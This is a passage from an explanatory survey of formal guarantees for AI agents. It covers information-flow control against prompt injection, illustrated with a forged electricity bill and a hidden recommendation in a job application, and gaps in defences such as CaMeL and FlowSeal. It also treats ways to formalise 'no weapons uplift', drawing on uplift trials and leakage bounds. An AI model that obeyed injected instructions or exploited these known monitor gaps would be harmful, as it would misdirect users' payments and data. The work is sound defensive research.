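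A language model's answers also vary by chance, so two runs may differ even if the secret has no effect. For such a system, the definition compares the probability distributions over outputs for two different secrets. Li and colleagues allow these distributions to differ by at most a tolerance δ. Strict noninterference sets δ to zero.

### How labels track influence

A verifier could in principle compare two copies of a language model, but the models are far too large for this. Information-flow control instead tracks where each value came from, and it needs no analysis of the model. For the electricity bill, it works as follows:

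1. The email starts with the label "untrusted" and the balance with the label "secret". The user's request and the address book have no label.
2. Any value computed from labelled values inherits all their labels. An amount that a model extracts from the email is untrusted. A sentence that combines this amount with the balance is both untrusted and secret.
3. Before each payment, a program checks the payee's label and blocks the payment if the payee is untrusted. Before each reply to the sender, it checks that the text is not secret.

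The program is an exact monitor because it needs only the labels, not the meaning of the email. It therefore treats a genuine bill and a forged one the same way. The rule restricts only the payee, so the amount may still come from the email.

Labels must also account for decisions that depend on untrusted data. Suppose the assistant pays City Water if the email mentions a late fee and City Power otherwise. Both names come from the address book, but the email determines which one the assistant uses. The tracker must therefore label whatever happens inside the branch as untrusted. It must also account for the branch that the program skips, because a value left unchanged as a result of the email also depends on the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL, a leading design, misses this case.

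The model itself is a bigger problem, because any token in a prompt can affect any token in the answer. The answer therefore has to inherit every label in the conversation. Once the assistant reads the email in its main conversation, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including the payee's name.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program. For the electricity bill, the program might find the latest bill, extract the amount, look up City Power in the address book and make the payment. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount, but it cannot call tools or change the program. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against the tool's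 policy before every call.

FIDES lets its planning model keep making decisions as results come in. It combines the labels of everything the model has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label and the labels of the arguments. If the planning model reads the email directly, it can no longer take actions that require a trusted context, even for a legitimate request. FIDES can avoid this by storing the email in a variable that the model does not read.

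According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed way of running an agent. FIDES deliberately does not track secrets through decisions that depend on data. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, partly because its privileged model can write any program.

These protections block legitimate work as well as attacks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without its policy checks and 18 with them. The sample is small, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 to 18. Girrens and Wang built a related system that fixes its whole plan before calling any tool. Turning on information-flow control cut one standard attack's success rate to zero, but also lowered the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the system completed from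 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in a sensitive action, which many legitimate tasks require.

### Declassification and endorsement

Even a perfect tracker could not make strict noninterference practical for the bill assistant. Suppose the assistant pays only if the balance covers the bill. City Power can then infer from the payment that the user had at least $80. To satisfy the confidentiality version, the assistant would have to ignore the balance when deciding whether to pay. The integrity version would similarly prevent it from paying a new biller whose account number appears only in the email.

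Declassification permits stated exceptions. For example, a rule might release whether the balance covers the bill, but nothing else about the balance. If δ(h) stands for the fact that the rule releases about a secret h, the requirement becomes

if δ(h) = δ(h′), then out(f(l, h)) = out(f(l, h′))

For an $80 bill, balances of $100 and $5,000 must look the same to City Power, because both cover it. Balances of $50 and $100 may look different, because only the second does. Each further bill reveals how the balance compares with another amount, so the rule may also need to limit the number of bills.

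The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which treats a particular untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest endorsing only a choice from a short, fixed list. A quarantined model could read the email and select one of eight billers in the address book. The email then controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the decision. It can still cause a payment to go to the wrong biller on the list, but not to an account outside it.

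*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that someone has to write a release policy for each task. For the bill assistant, the user or developer must decide which facts about the balance are harmless and how much influence an email should have. A proof can then show that the assistant follows these decisions.

### A language model that decides what to release

Some exceptions are too vague for a fixed rule. Suppose the assistant has read the balance and drafts the reply "I will pay on Friday, after my salary arrives." The reply contains no figure, but it suggests that the balance is low. Information-flow control would label this reply secret, but it would also label an unrelated reply secret, such as "Please send future bills as PDFs." A person or another system has to decide which replies reveal something about the balance.

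*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a language model to decide whether some outgoing messages reveal protected information. A program intercepts every outgoing message, allows those to approved recipients and blocks those to listed untrusted ones. For anyone else, it sends the draft and the relevant protected records to a separate model, which answers "SAFE" only if the draft reveals nothing derivable from the records. This model does not see the rest of the conversation, so the person asking for information cannot influence it through earlier messages.

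Their theorem states that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly outputs "SAFE". Labels guarantee that the check takes place, but the theorem doesn't limit how often the model is wrong. The declassifier is therefore a judge that can make the same kinds of error as the judges of harmful content discussed earlier.

In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues measured the model's contribution by replacing its answers with fixed ones. Against one attack, 24.9% of items leaked if the answer was always "SAFE", compared with 0.5% for the full system. If the answer was always "BLOCKED", 1.3% leaked, but FlowSeal completed none of the harmless tasks.

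The main errors involve meaning. The model sometimes misses a protected fact that the draft rephrases, and it sometimes blocks a draft that only mentions a record by name. FlowSeal also shared too little when sharing was appropriate. In a test where the owner of the records would consent if asked, it often failed to ask and shared only 32.7% of the requested items, while the other defences shared 61% to 86%. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the threats they consider, so these results do not show how FlowSeal would handle instructions hidden in an email.

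### A probabilistic theorem for agent programs

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents. Each value and each conversation with a model carries a label. An answer inherits the label of the conversation that produced it, even if it is a program that the agent then runs. A programmer can have a model read the email in a separate conversation, whose contents never enter the main one.

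The theorem has to allow for runs that never finish or that a policy check stops. Take two emails and suppose an observer can see only the payee:

| Outcome | With email A | With email B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays City Power | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pays City Water | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Does not finish | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The condition holds if the larger probability for each payee, added up over all payees, comes to at most 1. Here the total is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, so the two emails just meet the condition. If email B led to a payment to City Water with probability 0.15 and an unfinished run with probability 0.15, the total would be 1.05 and the condition would fail.

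If every run finishes, this condition requires the two distributions to be identical. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average probability of an unfinished run, which is 15% in the table. The guarantee is therefore weaker when checks often stop the program. Repeated attempts can also reveal more information than a single attempt, so the guarantee must cover any loop that retries a blocked task. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels.

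The proof treats the model as an unknown source of random answers, so it applies to a model of any size, with or without training to resist malicious instructions. Lean checked both the theorem and that the interpreter, the program that calls the model, behaves as the theorem assumes. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets. For example, if a programmer endorses a payee chosen from the email, the email may affect the payment, but the endorsement gives the email's sender no new way to learn the balance.

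Garby and colleagues also built Randori, an agent written in LLMbda. It first tests its plan on simulated data, so its corrections cannot depend on real untrusted text. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, about as many as CaMeL without its policy checks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In these tests, the model could endorse outside data in its plan, but it had to write the plan before seeing that data. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded on the two models tested, but task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for one and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other.

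### Relative security

Dongol avoids writing a release policy by comparing the assistant with an imaginary reference. The reference uses the same plan and has the same checks, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The assistant is relatively secure if an outsider can use it to tell apart two values of the user's data only when they could also do so using the reference.

Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant violates noninterference because its replies depend on the calendar. It satisfies relative security, even if the model sends the calendar because of a hidden instruction, since an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. It violates relative security if the model also sends a password reset code that the plan never discloses.

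Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents. A more general result, the fence theorem, covers every plan if the system removes all tools that a hidden instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call, that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that outsiders cannot see blocked calls.

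A fence would be safe but too restrictive for the bill assistant. If a hidden instruction could call the payment tool, the fence would have to remove that tool, and the assistant could not pay the bill it had just read. The user could instead approve each call. Dongol shows that approving a tool without specifying its arguments is not enough, because a hidden instruction can use the approval first, with different arguments. Approving the exact arguments prevents leaks through message content, but message timing can still reveal information.

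Under this definition, an assistant that sends City Power the full balance counts as relatively secure even if the reference only answers yes or no to one question from City Power, "Is the balance exactly $X?" This is because, for any two balances, some choice of X tells them apart. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference's question cannot depend on the secret, and this version rejects the assistant.

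Relative security also covers only leaks. It doesn't cover a hidden instruction that changes the payee without revealing any of the user's data, so the integrity requirement needs a separate proof.

### Measuring influence by degree

A label records that the email may have influenced an answer, but not how much. Geometric information flow (GIF), which Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) present in *GIF*, estimates the amount in bits. It considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage in a prompt and measures how much the next token would reveal about those changes. Let U be the random change, τ its variance in each direction, and Y the next token. Each λᵢ measures how strongly the model's token probabilities respond to a change in one direction. The theorem, also checked in Lean, gives the bound

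I(U; Y) ≤ ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ) + error

where I(U; Y) is the mutual information between the change and the token, and the error shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. If τ is 0.01 and the model responds in only one direction, with λ = 300, the main term is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

However, the theorem does not bound the error at τ = 0.01 or any other fixed value, so this 1 bit is an estimate rather than a certified maximum. The theorem also covers only small changes around one prompt. A different email is usually far away in embedding space, so GIF cannot show that the payee stays the same whatever the email contains.

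GIF is more useful for finding the passages that influenced an action most. In one example, a job application contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest. But strong influence can be legitimate, as when the amount of an electricity payment depends heavily on the bill.

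Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to a language model, which decides whether to allow the action. On two benchmarks, a small model given only the top three passages performed as well as GPT-5.5 did with the full record, at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the final decision still depends on a model's judgment of what the passages mean.

### Harmful requests from the user

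These systems protect users from other people. Girrens and Wang, for example, treat the user's request as trusted and exclude attacks by the user. If a user asks the bill assistant to pay a seller in the address book for illegal goods, the payment passes the integrity check because the payee does not depend on any untrusted email.

An answer can also satisfy every noninterference requirement in this section and still give the user weapons uplift. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the model answers from what it learned in training, no email or web page has influenced the answer and no private record has leaked. In LLMbda, the model is a fixed part of the system, so the knowledge stored in its weights carries no label.

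## Writing "no weapons uplift" as a limit on what a user learns

The main concern behind "never gives weapons uplift" is what a model may teach a user from its own knowledge, and noninterference does not limit that. Uplift compares a person's probability of succeeding at a task with the model, s₁, to the same person's probability without it, s₀. It can mean the difference s₁ - s₀ or the ratio s₁/s₀, and the two can give very different impressions. A rise from one in a million to four in a million is a ratio of four but a difference of only three in a million.

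Since nobody can observe the same person in both situations, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and compare the averages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that organisations mean different things by "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the word for a new model's improvement over an older one. The paper recommends that a claim name the people, the task, the kind of access, the alternative, the period and the size of the change. The claim that a model "never gives weapons uplift" specifies almost none of these.

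### How developers word their thresholds

AI developers publish thresholds for how much a model could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds describe what a model could do, not what a particular answer may contain. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in the article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

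| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

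Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, and gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Words such as "significantly" also leave room for interpretation. In its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its thresholds, read very literally, already covers many models because they make people more productive in general.

A baseline fixed in the past doesn't shift whenever a competitor releases a model. However, it is little help in judging what one more release would change, so Google also considers what other public models can already do. Both comparisons can mislead. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully report a one-point increase, yet after ten releases the chance has risen by ten points. Against a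 fixed baseline, the tenth model shows a ten-point increase, although withholding it would prevent only one point of that.

### What controlled trials found

Anthropic compared AI with the internet in its planning trials because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of these trials, in which Anthropic removed the model's safeguards and an outside firm graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for problems that people solve at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) makes it for work in a physical laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Reflection's model with a competitor's.

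| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan, with Claude and the internet or the internet only | "Notable" uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems, with AI or the internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work, with AI and the internet or the internet only | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
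| Anthropic, 2026 | 28 biologists with PhD-level training | Written laboratory plan, with Mythos Preview, an older Claude model or the internet only | 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the older model |
| Reflection | 20 novices | Written plan, with Beam or Kimi K3 | No statistically significant difference |

The laboratory result leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Only nine people completed the main tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

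*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, which partly explains why the trial didn't find more uplift. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more.

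Reflection concludes that neither Beam nor its competitor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot establish this by itself, because both might help equally. None of the trials could show that a model never gives material uplift either, because they report averages for volunteers, and a determined user might get more out of a model than the average participant did.

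### Leakage as a change in belief

The most direct attempt to turn such a requirement into mathematics comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They measure what a user believes instead of what the user achieves. For each dangerous question, they assume a set of impermissible answers, which the user must not learn. Let p be the user's belief in one of these answers before the conversation, and p′ the belief afterwards, both as probabilities. The leakage is

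p′ × ln(p′/p)

If the set contains several answers, their leakages add up.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, one of them impermissible, and the user has no idea which is right. If a conversation raises the user's belief in the impermissible answer from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6 = 1.15. If a second conversation raises another user's belief from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is larger, but the leakage is only 0.009 × ln 9 = 0.02. Without the factor p′, the second conversation would score 2.20 and the first 1.28, though the second user still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong.

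Mutual information would also include what the user learns about permissible answers. Glukhov and colleagues exclude this, so a user can become certain of a harmless answer without breaching the limit.

A judge that evaluates one answer at a time can miss leakage, which depends on the whole conversation. Their experiment confirmed that individually acceptable answers can combine into an impermissible one.

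### A guarantee over every user and query

Glukhov and colleagues call their guarantee information censorship. A mechanism between the model and the user provides it if the expected leakage is at most ε for every possible set of k queries and every prior belief in an assumed collection. The queries can include any wording of any prompt, so the guarantee doesn't need a norm ball or synonym set to define its inputs. The only judgments about meaning are in choosing which answers are impermissible and which prior beliefs to assume.

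The limits add up much as they do in differential privacy. If each query leaks at most ε, then k queries leak at most kε plus a term for how far the answers depend on each other. That term disappears if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. In the earlier example of the secret digit 7, the published digit and the hint each reveal nothing alone but together reveal the secret, so the extra term would have to account for all of the leakage.

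Their example of a mechanism gives the model's answer only some of the time and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. The share of queries it may answer is

t = ε / worst-case expected leakage

or 1 if the limit is higher than the worst case. With a worst case of 1.15 and a limit of 0.1, t is 0.1/1.15, or about 9%. To hold ten independent queries to the same total, each may leak only 0.01, and the share falls to 0.9%.

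The limit applies to an average, so it allows rare but complete leaks. If 10,000 people each ask the worst question once, about 870 of them get the full answer. Differential privacy limits the ratio between probabilities partly to rule out algorithms that leak in this way.

The proof of the additive rule also has a gap. The definition averages over the answers the model actually gives, but the proof averages over the answers the user expects. A model that knows more than the user will give true clues more often than the user expects. Suppose the model always supplies two independent clues, each ten times as likely if the dangerous answer is right as if it is wrong. One clue can leak at most about 0.925, whatever the user believed before, so the rule would limit the pair to 1.85. But a user who starts with a belief of 0.03 ends at about 0.76, which is a leakage of 2.4. The actual leakage over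 ten queries may therefore exceed the calculated limit.

### The cost in usefulness

If the safe reply is useless to an honest user, the mechanism reduces the model's usefulness to the same share t. At 9%, the user gets an answer to about one question in eleven. The most dangerous query determines this rate for all queries, including questions about cooking. A developer could exempt harmless questions, but would then need a judge to recognise them, and some questions that look harmless are parts of a dangerous one.

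A second theorem covers every mechanism that meets the limit, not just this one. It considers an honest user who wants to learn about some topic, and limits what they can learn from an answer to the sum of three amounts:

- the permitted leakage, ε
- whatever would still be uncertain about the honest user's topic to someone who knew the answer to the dangerous question
- how much the answer teaches a malicious user about permissible answers to the dangerous question

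The second amount is large for a question about medieval poetry, so the theorem hardly restricts the answer. It is close to zero when a vaccine researcher needs the same fact as an attacker. The researcher can learn little more than an attacker is allowed to, unless the answer also steers attackers towards harmless conclusions.

### Who supplies the answers and the beliefs

The theorems assume that the set of impermissible answers is already specified. On a multiple-choice test, someone can mark which options are impermissible. In free text, the set has to include every wording of every dangerous answer, and a complete list would itself be dangerous. A developer could let a judge decide which answers belong in the set, but the judge's errors would then carry over to the guarantee.

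The assumed prior beliefs affect the result just as much. For an expert whose belief rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the leakage is only 0.05. If the collection includes someone who starts at one in a million and could end at 0.9, the worst-case leakage is at least 12.3, and a limit of 0.1 allows the model to answer less than 1% of the time. Including users with ever lower priors would push that share towards zero.

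A prior belief also differs from the baseline in an uplift trial. Someone who has never studied chemistry may assign a very low probability to a fact they could look up in five minutes. If they learn it from the model, the formula counts that as leakage, even though a control group with internet access would find it too. To represent uplift, the priors would have to describe what people believe after using the alternatives to the model, and someone would need to measure those priors again as the alternatives change.

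### Belief and practical ability

A user who believes the right answer may still be unable to act on it. Anthropic notes that even a perfect written plan in its 2026 trial would leave a significant gap between the plan and carrying it out. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute how much protection this gap provides, arguing that security professionals rely too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience. If the paper is right, a given amount of leakage is more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggests.

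The measure can also miss uplift altogether. When an AI agent completes a task for someone, they may get the result without learning how to produce it. The leakage is zero because their beliefs about the method have not changed, but they now have something they could not have made alone. The measure can also miss the time an expert saves, since a person can save time without changing their mind about any answer. In Anthropic's tests, the typical specialist judged that Mythos Preview saved meaningful time.

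### Knowledge with good and bad uses

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that the abilities behind scientific progress could also help people misuse biology. Information censorship cannot separate the two uses when both depend on the same answer, because its definition does not include the user's intent. Existing safeguards already limit some legitimate use. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users of Claude Fable 5 to an older model.

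Anthropic reduces this loss of useful answers by exempting some trusted users from its classifiers. Under the definition, those users are no longer in the collection that the guarantee must cover, and the developer can answer them in full. The guarantee then doesn't limit what they learn, so protection against misuse depends on whether the developer has chosen the right people to trust.
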